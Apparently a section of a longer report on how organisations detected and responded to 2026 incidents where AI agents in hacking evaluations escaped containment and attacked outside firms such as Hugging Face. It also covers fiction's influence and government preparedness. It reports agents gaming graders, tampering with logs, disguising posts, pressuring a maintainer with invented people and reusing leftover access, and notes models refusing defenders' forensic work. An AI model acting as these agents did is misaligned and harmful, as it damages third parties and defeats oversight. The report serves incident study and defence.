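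Other companies shared what they knew. Kahn's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026) says that OpenAI published two technical reports on the attack. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that more than 40 organisations joined an alliance to develop and share security tools. However, *What Makes a Warning Shot?* (2026) argues that little about the attack was new and asks why this one had such an effect. If institutions had overlooked similar incidents before, it is too generous to say that one incident teaches everyone.

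Fast learning also depends on honest reports, and AI companies have reasons to play down the danger. *Thoughts on the recent OpenAI hack* suggests that OpenAI disclosed its part because Hugging Face had already gone public. Khlaaf sees an incentive for companies to exaggerate the danger too, because describing agents as having a will of their own excuses the company and makes its product look powerful. Outsiders therefore have reason to distrust a company's account whether it is reassuring or alarming.

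A capable agent can learn from published defences too, which is why Generous and colleagues want more secrecy. Secrecy matters most for defences that rely on surprise, such as a list of the signs by which investigators spot an agent. Other defences, such as cancelling a password, still work when the agent knows about them. Openness can also favour defenders. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that powerful tools for finding software flaws became central to defence even though anyone could download them, partly because defenders have deeper access to their own systems.

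### Where the two sides part

Both sides accept that people have warned about AI agents and that institutions can learn. They disagree on four points.

| Point | If foresight and learning prevail | If institutions are naive | What would help to decide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Staff know what they are looking at, because the danger is widely known | Specialists know, but the person who gets the alert does not | How staff classify their first case |
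| Preparation | Public concern leads to plans, money and practice | People argue about the signs until an attack comes | Which plans existed, and had been rehearsed, before the first case |
| Fit of old defences | Measures against human attackers stop agents too | Those measures miss what an agent depends on | What stopped the agent, and whether it had to be invented |
| Speed of learning | A warning spreads faster than the next attack | Makers hold back information, and agents adapt | Adaptation lag, and whether a second institution does better than the first |

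Institutions that recognise a novel agent late and respond clumsily can still recover if the first encounter does little damage and the lesson spreads. If the first capable agent does irreversible harm, learning quickly afterwards will not help, so foresight and existing defences must already be good enough.

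## How organisations reacted when AI agents broke into their systems in 2026

In July and August 2026, the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic and the AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests AI models, disclosed that AI agents had attacked outsiders during tests of the agents' hacking skills. Nobody had told the agents to attack these particular companies and people, which makes them novel AI agents rather than tools. The incidents are the closest so far to a first encounter, and the published dates show who noticed the agents and how long it took.

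The most serious case began with ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. OpenAI ran it with some safeguards off to measure the models' full ability, and relied on an isolated environment to contain them. The agents got out and broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test.

### Eight weeks of warning signs at OpenAI

According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the trouble began on 12 May, when an agent that needed a missing file left a note on an internal software server asking other agents to upload it. Others found the note and left their own, and the server gradually became an unplanned message board. Around 26 May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission.

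On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to agents taking ExploitGym and also found the message board. On-call staff still advised that the test did not need to stop. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) fairly treats both episodes as missed warnings, although such signs are easier to recognise in hindsight.

This was an unusual case of recognition failure (level 1), because the staff knew that AI agents were responsible and roughly what the agents were doing, yet did not treat the activity as a threat. One likely reason is that they expected a hacking test to produce activity that looks like hacking.

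Late on 4 July the agents' activity overloaded the server and took it down. An alert followed on 5 July, and this time responders found an unauthorised account and signs that the agents had gained administrator access to the server. They took the server offline and cancelled the agents' passwords and access keys. By the next day they had blocked the known weaknesses and told the software's maker about the flaw. Even then, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of detecting and handling incidents did not understand that the agents had been communicating or why it mattered.

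OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July. By 8 July agents were on the internet again and had set up a new message board. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used the board between 7 and 13 July.

OpenAI's response on 5 July was inappropriate (level 2), although it was quick and competent by the standards of an ordinary break-in. Closing a flaw and cancelling passwords will often get rid of a human intruder, or at least slow him down. But after OpenAI closed the flaw, it gave hard tasks to more agents of the same kind, some of which it had trained while the first message board existed. These agents looked for another way out and found one within a day.

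OpenAI decided whether the agents ran at all, so it had a much stronger defence available than repairing flaws. That weighs against calling this level 3, although one could argue that repairing flaws is the right defence and the agents outperformed it.

### A weekend at Hugging Face

The agents got into Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July and remained active there until Monday 13 July. *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion*, the timeline Hugging Face published two weeks later, reconstructs about 17,600 actions, starting with the agents' preparations on other companies' systems on 9 July. About two-thirds of the actions fell on the Saturday and Sunday, according to the daily breakdown in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

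Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on Thursday 16 July, dates the detection of the intrusion to "earlier this week", probably Monday. The company credits its alert-sorting system, which uses a language model, with connecting the signals that revealed the intrusion. According to noze, several security tools produced signals during the attack, but the alerts were not rated severe enough and nobody connected them in time. The two accounts are compatible if the system made the connection late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part of the problem.

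Hugging Face's response looks ineffective (level 3). It had the right kind of detection, but the detection was slower than the agents. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that the agents went from a first foothold to full control of several groups of servers in under 13 hours. However, human intruders also like to attack on weekends, and an alert rated too low would have helped them too.

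Hugging Face responded well once it noticed the intrusion. It closed the way in, removed the intruder from its systems, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. None of this required it to find a culprit first, so there was no sign of level 2. It also reported the attack to law enforcement, but did not rely on them to stop it.

Within days of detecting the intrusion, Hugging Face publicly identified the attacker as an autonomous AI agent system and said the intrusion matched a scenario the industry "has been forecasting". This is good evidence that foresight helps recognition. But Hugging Face recognised only part of what it was facing. It did not know which model the agents used, and suggested either a commercial model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or a freely available one without any. Both suggestions fit a human attacker with a new tool. The disclosure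 did not mention the possibility that an AI developer had lost track of its own test.

The gap seems to have harmed Hugging Face little. It removed the agents before it knew whose they were, as one would expect if a missing category doesn't weaken the defence. Knowing the source would have mattered more to everyone else, because the agents were still active inside OpenAI.

The AI agents that broke into Hugging Face left thousands of records mixed with their own commentary and with test code that looked like malicious software. A human intruder would be less likely to cause this problem. Investigators could not tell the test code from real malicious software, so the company rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. This was expensive but hardly excessive, because some of the code could have been dangerous. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a post-mortem for security managers, explains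 in an article for the training organisation SANS that most response plans assume an attacker who pauses between phases, gets tired of failing and leaves real evidence. He thinks rebuilding is better than trying to reconstruct an attack from evidence that may be partly invented.

### How OpenAI found its own agents

After reading Hugging Face's disclosure, OpenAI contacted the company on 17 July as a customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. Hugging Face had described a swarm of AI agents that appeared to run on software for security research. OpenAI had found agents from a security test in control of one of its servers less than two weeks earlier. Yet OpenAI's chronology shows no link between the two until 20 July. This was level 1 again, and more serious than in June because a detailed public description was now available.

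On 19 July a monitoring tool at OpenAI raised another alert, which staff at first had no reason to connect with Hugging Face. They traced it to ExploitGym and this time stopped the test. The next day they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had collected, and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of the credentials after a break-in to its own systems, and that its investigation had found the name of an OpenAI server. On 21 July OpenAI announced that its models were responsible.

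Responders acted correctly on the last alert, but the agents were again faster. The alert came at 12:03 UTC on 19 July. At 16:48 an agent still managed to create a new administrator account, and responders removed the agents' accounts in the first hours of 20 July. OpenAI then cut off most network access from its research systems, and on 25 July it stopped all work with the model that had led the intrusion.

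Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, wrote that if OpenAI was fully unaware of what its agents were doing, its ability to monitor them was in doubt. The later technical report showed that OpenAI was not fully unaware, since at least two groups of staff had seen parts of the problem. However, it had no rule for when such observations should lead to a decision to stop.

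OpenAI concedes that agents can behave in ways that do not fit the usual categories of safety or security incident. It has also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning, which it estimates would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. But an alert had also reached staff on 27 June, so a new rule about responding to alerts may matter more than the monitoring. OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so the on-call staff in June would have needed a reason to let the test continue.

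### Safeguards that stopped the defenders

To analyse the attack quickly, Hugging Face first turned to leading commercial AI models. This required sending them many real attack commands, which the models' safeguards blocked because they could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Forlini identifies the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, which refused much of the work.

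The investigators switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download and run. It helped them do in hours what would usually have taken days. Running the model on their own machines also kept the stolen credentials from leaving the company.

AI developers designed these safeguards mainly to stop models from helping people commit crimes. In this case, OpenAI had switched off its own models' safeguards for the test, so safeguards restrained the defenders but not the attacker. From the developers' side, this resembles level 2, because a measure suited to one threat hindered the response to another.

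Still, the attacker's novelty did not cause the refusals. Records of a human break-in contain the same sort of commands, so the safeguards would presumably have blocked those too. The agents did make the investigators need help more badly, since few teams could read more than 17,000 events by hand during an emergency.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose a model they can run themselves and check it before an incident happens, but did not argue for weaker safeguards. Lee gives the same advice for SANS, and does not think a process for requesting an exception from an AI company is an adequate fallback. Readers of Hugging Face's disclosure disagreed about whether a small firm could afford the hardware.

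### The attacks that Anthropic and AISI found

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review that followed OpenAI's announcement. The review began on 23 July and covered 141,006 runs of hacking tests. Anthropic stopped all such tests that day, and by the next day it had found six runs in which its Claude models broke into the systems of three organisations. The earliest run was in April. In the worst case, Claude reached a database with several hundred rows of real data.

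Anthropic notified the three organisations on 27 July. The two it reached had not noticed anything. This appears to be level 1, but Claude had got in by basic methods such as guessing weak passwords, and the organisations might well have missed a human intruder too.

Anthropic's own failure is clearer. It had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding with an outside testing company. The evidence was in Anthropic's files for up to three months. In all four runs against one organisation, the model had written in its reasoning that the system it was attacking appeared to be real. Nobody at Anthropic was checking the records for attacks on real systems, though anyone who did would have seen the problem.

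One existing defence did catch an agent. In another incident, Claude put malicious code on a public software registry, and the registry's automatic security system removed it after about an hour. By then 15 real systems had run the code, including one belonging to a security company, and Claude used credentials from that machine to get further into the company's systems.

AISI's case is the best documented example of a quick response. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, it ran a set of hacking challenges 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, between 25 and 28 July, agents took 19 actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to put pressure on the volunteer who maintained it.

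On the morning of 28 July, AISI's general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began examining the agent's activity within minutes, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines. But this monitoring was not designed to watch the test, and its alert came three days after the first unwanted action.

The maintainer had meanwhile refused the code. A member of the public was also suspicious of it and opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. Neither needed to know that the contributor was an AI agent, because checking code from strangers is already good practice. AISI warns that the margin was narrow in several cases and depended on people being vigilant.

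AISI's agents began to misbehave four days after OpenAI's public disclosure, in a test that gave them open access to the internet. AISI had accepted the risk of open access with earlier models, and it concedes that it did not reconsider soon enough as models improved. Other institutions will probably take longer to adapt, since AISI was set up to find such behaviour and still did not change its tests within four days.

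| Who had to notice | Activity began | What revealed it | Delay | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, about its own agents | 12 May | A team's observation, then alerts and an outage | Two weeks to the first sighting, nearly eight to the first shutdown | 1, then 2, then 3 |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | AI-assisted sorting of alerts | About two days | 3 |
| Anthropic, about its own agents | April | A review prompted by OpenAI's disclosure | Up to three months | 1 |
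| The organisations Claude entered | April or later | Anthropic told them | Two had not noticed by 27 July | 1, or weak security |
| AISI, about its own agents | 25 July | General security monitoring | Three days | 1 when designing the test, none after the alert |
| The software maintainer | 25 to 28 July | A person reviewing code | Caught before approval | None |

Among the defenders, the longest delays were at OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies that owned the agents. Both understood AI agents better than almost anyone, had given these agents their tasks and held the records of what they did. Hugging Face and the maintainer knew much less, but they were looking at something that came from outside and did not belong there. This supports the naivety argument's claim about trusted insiders more than its claim about intruders.

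### Rogue agents, genies or accidents

People who agree on these facts still disagree about how to describe what the agents did. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* used the usual word, "rogue", for AISI's case. Willison calls the Hugging Face incident an "accidental attack". In a note on AISI's test, Willison (2026) wrote that the institute had "accidentally attacked" other companies, which puts the responsibility on the tester. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, writes of "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended.

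Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the training meant to make a model act as its developers intend. It argues that the models believed they were in an exercise, and that the newest of the three stopped when it concluded that its target was real. The other two fit this account less well. Opus 4.7 continued after recognising a real system, and Mythos 5 reasoned that its plan would be wrong on the real internet but then decided, on poor evidence, that it was in a simulation.

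OpenAI's agents are even harder to describe as confused. Greenblatt reports that they worked together for days on ways to trick the test's scoring system and tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI itself calls their behaviour misaligned. Heidy Khlaaf objects that the word "rogue" excuses a company's poor engineering, which is a good objection whether or not the agents were confused.

The label matters because it affects how defenders respond. "Accident" reasonably describes what the organisations intended, but it is a poor guide to what the agents would do next. A defender who sees an accident would repair the environment and carry on, as OpenAI did between 5 and 7 July, but that approach failed within a day. Treating the agents as adversaries means assuming that they will respond to each repair, and therefore stopping them before repairing anything.

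People also judge an attack by who seems to be behind it. In *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, Schneier (2026) thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the same agents had come from a Chinese company. He also compares it to the Morris worm, an experimental program that escaped onto the early internet in 1988, and asks why nobody has prosecuted OpenAI, though that question concerns criminal law rather than detection. If he is right about the Chinese company, institutions still decide how alarmed to be by looking for a human actor, as supporters of the naivety view claim.

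### How much the test conditions explain

Sceptics can reasonably say that these tests were badly configured. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access and, as the law firm Pinsent Masons notes, had not explicitly told them what they must not do there. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to think the task had no permitted solution. OpenAI found that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These were 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. When OpenAI later ran the test with the instructions and software that its customers use, the agents' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than 100-fold in some experiments.

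These facts explain much of the agents' misbehaviour, and they are a good reason not to expect the same from an ordinary office assistant. They don't explain all of it, because AISI points out that some of its agents misbehaved even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

The sceptical reading is also less relevant to how institutions reacted. Hugging Face did not configure the test, and it had to deal with an intruder whatever the cause. Institutions routinely make configuration mistakes, so a mistaken setting is a normal way for a novel agent to escape. Anthropic's mistaken setting went unnoticed for up to three months, which is evidence about how well institutions detect such problems.

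Another sceptical argument, more damaging to the naivety view, appears in SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model*, which says that the attacker's speed and autonomy were new but its moves were not. noze similarly attributes the worst of the damage at Hugging Face to ordinary weaknesses, such as an account mistakenly given far too much power. A skilled human could have used the same weaknesses. None of these organisations has published a comparable record for human intruders, so Hugging Face's two days might be slow or fast by its own standards.

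The sample is also small and skewed. When only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed incidents, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *What Anthropic’s July 30 Evaluation Review Adds for Organizations Deploying AI Agents* cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. AISI's report added another case, but every case comes from an organisation that looked for incidents and published what it found. Companies that have never searched their records are missing from the sample, so the true delays could be longer.

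### An intruder that wanted only the answers

The agents were also unusually easy opponents in that they had a narrow goal. In the timeline that Schneier quotes, Hugging Face concludes that the whole intrusion was an attempt to cheat on the test. The only customer content the agents opened was five datasets that seemed to contain test problems and solutions. Adrien Carreira, who helped write the timeline, told Forlini that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Whenever it ran a destructive command on the company's cloud systems, it used a setting that only simulates the effect.

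An agent trying to stay hidden would have behaved differently. OpenAI took its server offline in July because the agents had overloaded it, and a more careful agent would have kept its activity low. OpenAI also found that its agents tried to deceive the automatic graders, but it found little sign that they tried to deceive human reviewers. AISI's agent went further and edited its earlier posts to look harmless when somebody challenged it, but it still chose a route that set off an ordinary security alarm.

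Institutions would therefore probably take longer than they did in these incidents to detect an equally capable agent that was trying to persist, and would probably do worse at cleaning up after it. On 19 July, agents running on a different OpenAI model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and used them to regain an administrator's access. Some of AISI's agents likewise reused accounts that a previous agent had created. In both cases, access outlasted the agent that first obtained it, which could happen without any agent seeking its own survival.

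OpenAI took some time to find every copy of the model, even though it was not hiding. By 23 July, staff had reported that all work involving the family of models behind the intrusion had stopped. On 29 July, they found and shut down one more version, which they had missed because it was handling so little traffic.

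## Whether science fiction helps or hinders recognition

Prey that have never met a particular predator judge it by the enemies they already know. People can also judge a threat by fictional enemies, and most people saw a dangerous AI in a film long before any agent broke into Hugging Face. In OpenAI's *R2 or T2?*, a survey about AI in popular culture, 54% of respondents said that AI as portrayed in film and television was already real or would eventually become real. A fictional enemy could substitute for prior experience, but only if it draws attention to cues that real agents give off.

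### The film villain and the agents of 2026

The philosopher Stephen Cave and the literary scholar Kanta Dihal surveyed 300 works of fiction and non-fiction for *Hopes and Fears for Intelligent Machines in Fiction and Reality*. They paired four hopes with four fears, such as the hope of a life free of work with the fear of becoming redundant, and found that control links the hope and fear in each pair. The Royal Society's *Portrayals and perceptions of AI and why they matter*, which draws on four workshops held in 2017 and 2018, cites an analysis of more than 100,000 film subtitles that also found control, or its loss, to be a recurring theme in films about AI. Stories about losing control of AI therefore predicted the events of July 2026 fairly well, at least in plot.

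The cues in these stories are less accurate. The Royal Society describes a machine with a humanlike body that rises against its makers, as in Karel Čapek's 1920 play *R.U.R.* and the *Terminator* films. *A sci-fi MI- és robotképeinek társadalmi hatása* (Pintér, 2026), a Hungarian review of research on science fiction, cites the media scholar Luke Goode on another common feature, the awakening, in which a machine becomes conscious and turns on humanity. Well-known films also show a single mind, such as Skynet in *Terminator*, and a machine that states its intentions openly, as when the computer HAL in *2001* tells an astronaut that it will not let him back into the ship.

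| Feature | In well-known films | AI agents in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Body | A humanoid robot, often armed | Software on company servers, noticed through alerts and an outage |
| Single mind | One system with one will | About 1,200 agents leaving one another notes |
| Awakening | A moment when the machine becomes conscious and changes sides | No such moment; the trouble began with a request for a missing file |
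| Hatred of humans | It wants to kill or enslave people | OpenAI's agents wanted the answers to a test |
| Open declaration | It announces what it intends | They told no human, though their records held the evidence |

The single mind of science fiction is the least clear mismatch, because many of the agents were copies of the same model and worked together. But a defender who expects one mind may stop looking after shutting down one agent, and OpenAI found a stray version of its model as late as two weeks after the attack.

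The last row matters most for recognition. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer that uses data from the AI evaluator METR, counts roughly 700 agents whose records show that they took part in the attack. Three considered warning humans, but METR found no evidence that any of them did, so anyone waiting for an announcement would not have received one.

The experts interviewed for *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) also saw no hatred. Alan Woodward, a professor of cybersecurity, said the agent had cheated at a task it was given rather than gone rogue. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, would accept "rogue" for behaviour so far from what OpenAI intended, but not if the word implies that the agent had malicious goals of its own.

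Film-makers have good reasons for portraying AI as they do, but they aren't aiming for accuracy. The Royal Society points out that viewers identify easily with human actors, that conflict holds attention, and that studios prefer to repeat what has already sold. Casting AI as the villain is also partly a Western habit. The Royal Society's *Why portrayals and perceptions of AI matter* (2018) contrasts the Terminator with Japanese fiction, where an intelligent machine is more often a friend or a tool. Some older stories are closer to real AI. In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops*, people depend on a bodiless system that is present everywhere, until it fails.

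### *WarGames* and the directive of 1984

The best evidence that fiction can prepare an institution concerns computer break-ins rather than AI. Fred Kaplan's *Dark Territory*, a history of cyber war, opens with President Reagan watching *WarGames* at Camp David on 4 June 1983. In the film, a teenager gets into a military computer, thinks he has found a new game and nearly starts a nuclear war. Four days later, at a meeting about missiles and arms talks, Reagan retold the plot and asked General John Vessey, the top US military officer, whether it could really happen. A week later Vessey told him that the problem was "much worse than you think". Memos, working groups and studies followed, and in September 1984 Reagan signed NSDD-145, which Kaplan considers the first White House directive on what people now call cyber warfare.

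The film was plausible because its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at the RAND Corporation. In a 1967 paper, Ware had warned that anyone who broke into one part of a shared network could get into the rest. The chief scientist of ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, found the paper annoying and begged his superior not to burden the project with security. When the screenwriters later asked Ware whether an outsider could dial into an air-defence computer, he said yes, because officers who wanted to work from home at weekends left a way in. Engineers had set Ware's warning aside, but it reached the president through the film 16 years later.

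The link from the film to Reagan's question is strong if Kaplan's account is right, since Reagan described the plot before he asked. MEL Magazine's *An Oral History of How the Movie ‘WarGames’ Inspired Ronald Reagan’s Cybersecurity Policies* also recounts this scene, but it cites Kaplan, so it is not independent confirmation. The link from the question to the directive is weaker. Vessey could answer quickly because he asked Donald Latham, the Pentagon's liaison with the National Security Agency (NSA), and the NSA already knew from its own spying how easily others could get in. The directive also stated that foreign intelligence agencies were already exploiting these weaknesses extensively. Officials who knew this might eventually have obtained a directive without the film. The film probably changed the timing and the level of attention more than the directive's content.

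The directive NSDD-145 put the NSA in charge of securing all computer networks in the United States, and members of Congress objected to giving a secret intelligence agency that role. Computer security then disappeared from high-level politics for a dozen years. When intruders broke into government systems under President Clinton, senior officials who did not remember the directive were shocked by a threat they thought was new. They were in a similar position to prey that have lost their fear of a predator during a long isolation.

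Reagan also acted on only half of the film's warning. He asked about the break-in, and the directive named foreign spies, terrorists and criminals, which were kinds of threat officials already recognised. *WarGames* also warned about the military computer itself, which cannot tell a game from a real war and goes on playing after the boy wants to stop. In 2026, some of Anthropic's models similarly mistook real organisations for targets in an exercise and attacked them.

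Forty years later, President Joe Biden also watched a film at Camp David, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, whose villain is a rogue AI without a body. His deputy chief of staff, Bruce Reed, told the Associated Press in 2023 that Biden had found more to worry about in it. Biden signed an executive order on AI that October, but his staff had been working on AI policy since before the film came out, so the film can at most have added urgency.

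Officials can also borrow a defence from fiction. In the University of Cambridge's *From Homer to HAL*, Dihal says that a 100-page US Navy report referred to Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics. She finds this "slightly terrifying" because Asimov invented the laws as a storytelling device. An institution that relied on them would have recognised the threat but chosen a defence that exists only in stories, which is a level 2 failure.

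### What surveys and experiments have found

Researchers have mostly studied whether fiction changes attitudes to AI, and the effects they found are small. *Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) reports an experiment with 1,936 US adults in March 2020. Participants read that AI could solve many of the world's problems, that it could end humanity, both statements, or neither. They also saw pictures of virtual assistants, friendly robots or the film villains Skynet and Ultron, or no pictures. The pictures alone made no significant difference. Support for AI was 0.17 standard deviations higher after the hopeful text than after the frightening one. The pictures mattered somewhat in combination with the text. On a scale from 0 to 4, support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw the villains with the frightening text and highest (2.70) among those who saw the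 virtual assistants with the hopeful text.

For *Does Science Fiction Influence Political Fact?*, Kevin Young and Charli Carpenter asked 1,000 Americans about autonomous weapons. Overall, calling the weapons "killer robots" did not increase opposition, and neither did asking about science-fiction films first. But people who had seen many of these films opposed the weapons more than others did, and opposed them even more when asked about the films first.

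Science-fiction viewers can be more supportive of AI as well as more worried about it. According to the University of Delaware, 67% of frequent viewers in the March 2020 survey wanted more development of AI, against 55% of people who never watch science fiction. *Artists or art thieves?* (Brewer, Cuddy and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,035 Americans in which science-fiction viewers were more likely both to support AI-made art and to expect it to take jobs. These are correlations, and people who already like technology may choose to watch films about it. Pintér's review concludes that fiction has no simple, uniform effect on the public.

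The most recent experiment tested non-fiction. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 815 people in the United States. Most read neutral articles about AI, written either in language that attributed human traits to it or in plainer words, and the wording made little difference to their opinions. A separate group of 97 read articles about catastrophic dangers. Afterwards they were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society and less confident in safety testing, but it was unclear whether they worried more about losing control of AI. If films work the same way, what happens in the story affects opinions of AI more than whether the AI is described in human terms.

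There is slight evidence that people look for the wrong cues. In a survey by SWPS University in Poland, the most common worry about AI was that it could take a human form (48%), just ahead of the worry that it could become independent of humans (47%). The first worry probably comes from films, though we can't tell from the survey.

All this is weak evidence about recognition, because people can dislike AI without being able to spot a dangerous agent. Researchers could test recognition directly by showing a science fiction film to one of two groups of security staff, then giving both groups the same activity logs, some of which include a rogue agent's activity. They would then count how many rogue agents each group found and how many harmless systems it reported by mistake.

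They would need to count both false alarms and missed threats because a wrong cue can increase both, which makes it worse than too much suspicion. A defender who merely becomes more suspicious raises more false alarms but misses fewer threats. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 AI systems are dangerous, and that one of those ten and 50 of the harmless ones talk like a film villain. An official who judges systems by how they talk will raise 51 alarms, 50 of them false, and miss nine of the ten dangerous systems.

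### Missing a real threat

Science fiction might lead an official to overlook an AI agent that has no body and makes no threats, such as one that quietly misroutes military supplies. This is plausible, but there is little evidence that it has happened. Nothing in the 2026 disclosures suggests that staff at OpenAI or Anthropic overlooked what their agents were doing because they expected AI to resemble the Terminator. OpenAI's staff more likely mistook the activity for a normal part of a hacking test.

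There is better evidence that people dismiss a warning because it sounds like a story. City AM's *Malevolent superintelligence?*, an opinion article, mocks Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that uses up the world's resources to make paperclips, calling it "straight out of The Sorcerer's Apprentice". Goethe's poem is a good likeness of the agents of July 2026. The enchanted broom has no malice, but it keeps fetching water after the apprentice wants it to stop, and when he chops it in two, both halves carry on. *WarGames* was also fiction, but it portrayed a real weakness.

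Pintér describes research by Jenny Kitzinger, who interviewed scientists and policymakers and concluded that science fiction gives experts an alibi. They can blame films for the public's fears and avoid discussing whether those fears are justified. Young and Carpenter's survey supports her conclusion. Defenders of autonomous weapons accused campaigners of scaremongering with images from popular culture, yet few respondents mentioned science fiction when they explained their worries in their own words. According to the Royal Society, many British news outlets illustrate stories about AI safety with the Terminator, and this makes the alibi easier to use.

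The films also mislead people about what makes an incident serious. Higgins (2026), in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives*, calls the reaction to the July attack panicked, because OpenAI had not properly restricted the agents and they were following a logical path to an outside server. He may be right about the cause, but Hugging Face still faced an expensive clean-up. Defenders need to know what an intruder can reach and what would make it stop much more urgently than they need to know whether it is malicious.

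### Raising the alarm about a harmless system

People feared harmless machines long before chatbots. Brewminate, a history website, retells a probably apocryphal story in which sailors found a clockwork girl that belonged to Descartes and threw her overboard in horror. When an early version of Alan Turing's ACE computer, which could only calculate, went on display, the press found it "pretty nearly as frightening as the atom bomb", according to Oxford University Press (2018).

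Today the misleading cue is more likely to be what an AI says. Language models are trained on text that includes science fiction, so a chatbot can produce a threat or a plea for its life like a film character. In 2022 Blake Lemoine, an engineer at Google, said publicly that the company's chatbot LaMDA was sentient, after it wrote that it feared being switched off. Such statements are poor evidence of danger, whether or not machines can be conscious. A chatbot that threatens humanity but has no tools, accounts or passwords can do less harm than a polite agent with administrator access.

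Staff should still pay attention to what a model writes, though. Unlike LaMDA's sentence, the Anthropic model's note that its target appeared to be real was about something the model was doing at the time, so a responder could have checked it against the network records. Someone who receives a report of a menacing AI could therefore start with what the system has done and can access, and consider its menacing words later.

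False alarms use up analysts' time and make the next alarm easier to ignore. The Royal Society worries that governments could make a similar mistake, regulating things that do not need it while neglecting duller problems such as the robustness of digital infrastructure. But it also reports that some workshop participants thought fear of nuclear power had helped, because it led engineers to build safety into their work. Some false alarms may be worth accepting if fear has that effect.

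People can also retell a real incident as if it were a film villain's story. Marcus (2026), in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account*, criticises a viral post by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that described OpenAI's agents as three successive "secret AI civilizations". Marcus cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who accepts that the agents did unexpectedly bad things but objects to the language. In October, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, criticised a Netflix documentary about the attack for sensationalism and omissions, as Rockweew (2026) reports in *CEO do Hugging Face critica documentário da Netflix sobre ataque de IA*. Many future defenders will know the incident from versions like these.

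Heidy Khlaaf complains that the word "rogue" excuses the company, which is partly a claim about how such language affects an audience. Hou and colleagues tested a similar claim by asking participants to rank the user, the developer and the AI system by responsibility for a harm. Describing the AI in human terms made little or no difference to the ranking. But the participants read only a few pages, once, so the study did not test the effect of decades of exposure, such as growing up with the *Terminator* films.

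## What governments have prepared, and how officials fared in exercises

If foresight protects institutions, warnings about AI agents should have led governments to prepare. Preparation has four stages: officials name the threat, someone has a duty to report it, someone has a plan for it, and the people who would carry out the plan have practised. By late 2026 several governments had named loss of control as a danger, and a few had introduced reporting duties. There was much less evidence of plans for an uncontrolled AI agent, and officials who took part in exercises mostly discovered gaps in their preparation.

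### Naming the danger

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists "artificial intelligence security" incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026). Two months later, President Xi Jinping called for early warning and emergency response systems for AI. The European Union's Code of Practice for developers of general-purpose AI models treats loss of control as one of four catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, a law on the most capable ("frontier") models, covers models that might evade their developer's control.

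National governments therefore have a category for the threat, which counts against level 1 at the top of government, but the category is vague. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Apollo Research, 2025) compared definitions of loss of control and found that some include failures that already happen, while others cover only highly advanced or superintelligent AI. An official may therefore know the term but not whether it applies to a particular case.

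### Duties to report

| Place | Deadline for developers | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | In force since January 2026 |
| New York | 72 hours | In force from January 2027 |
| European Union | 2 days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches | A voluntary code, which developers can use to show that they meet binding duties |

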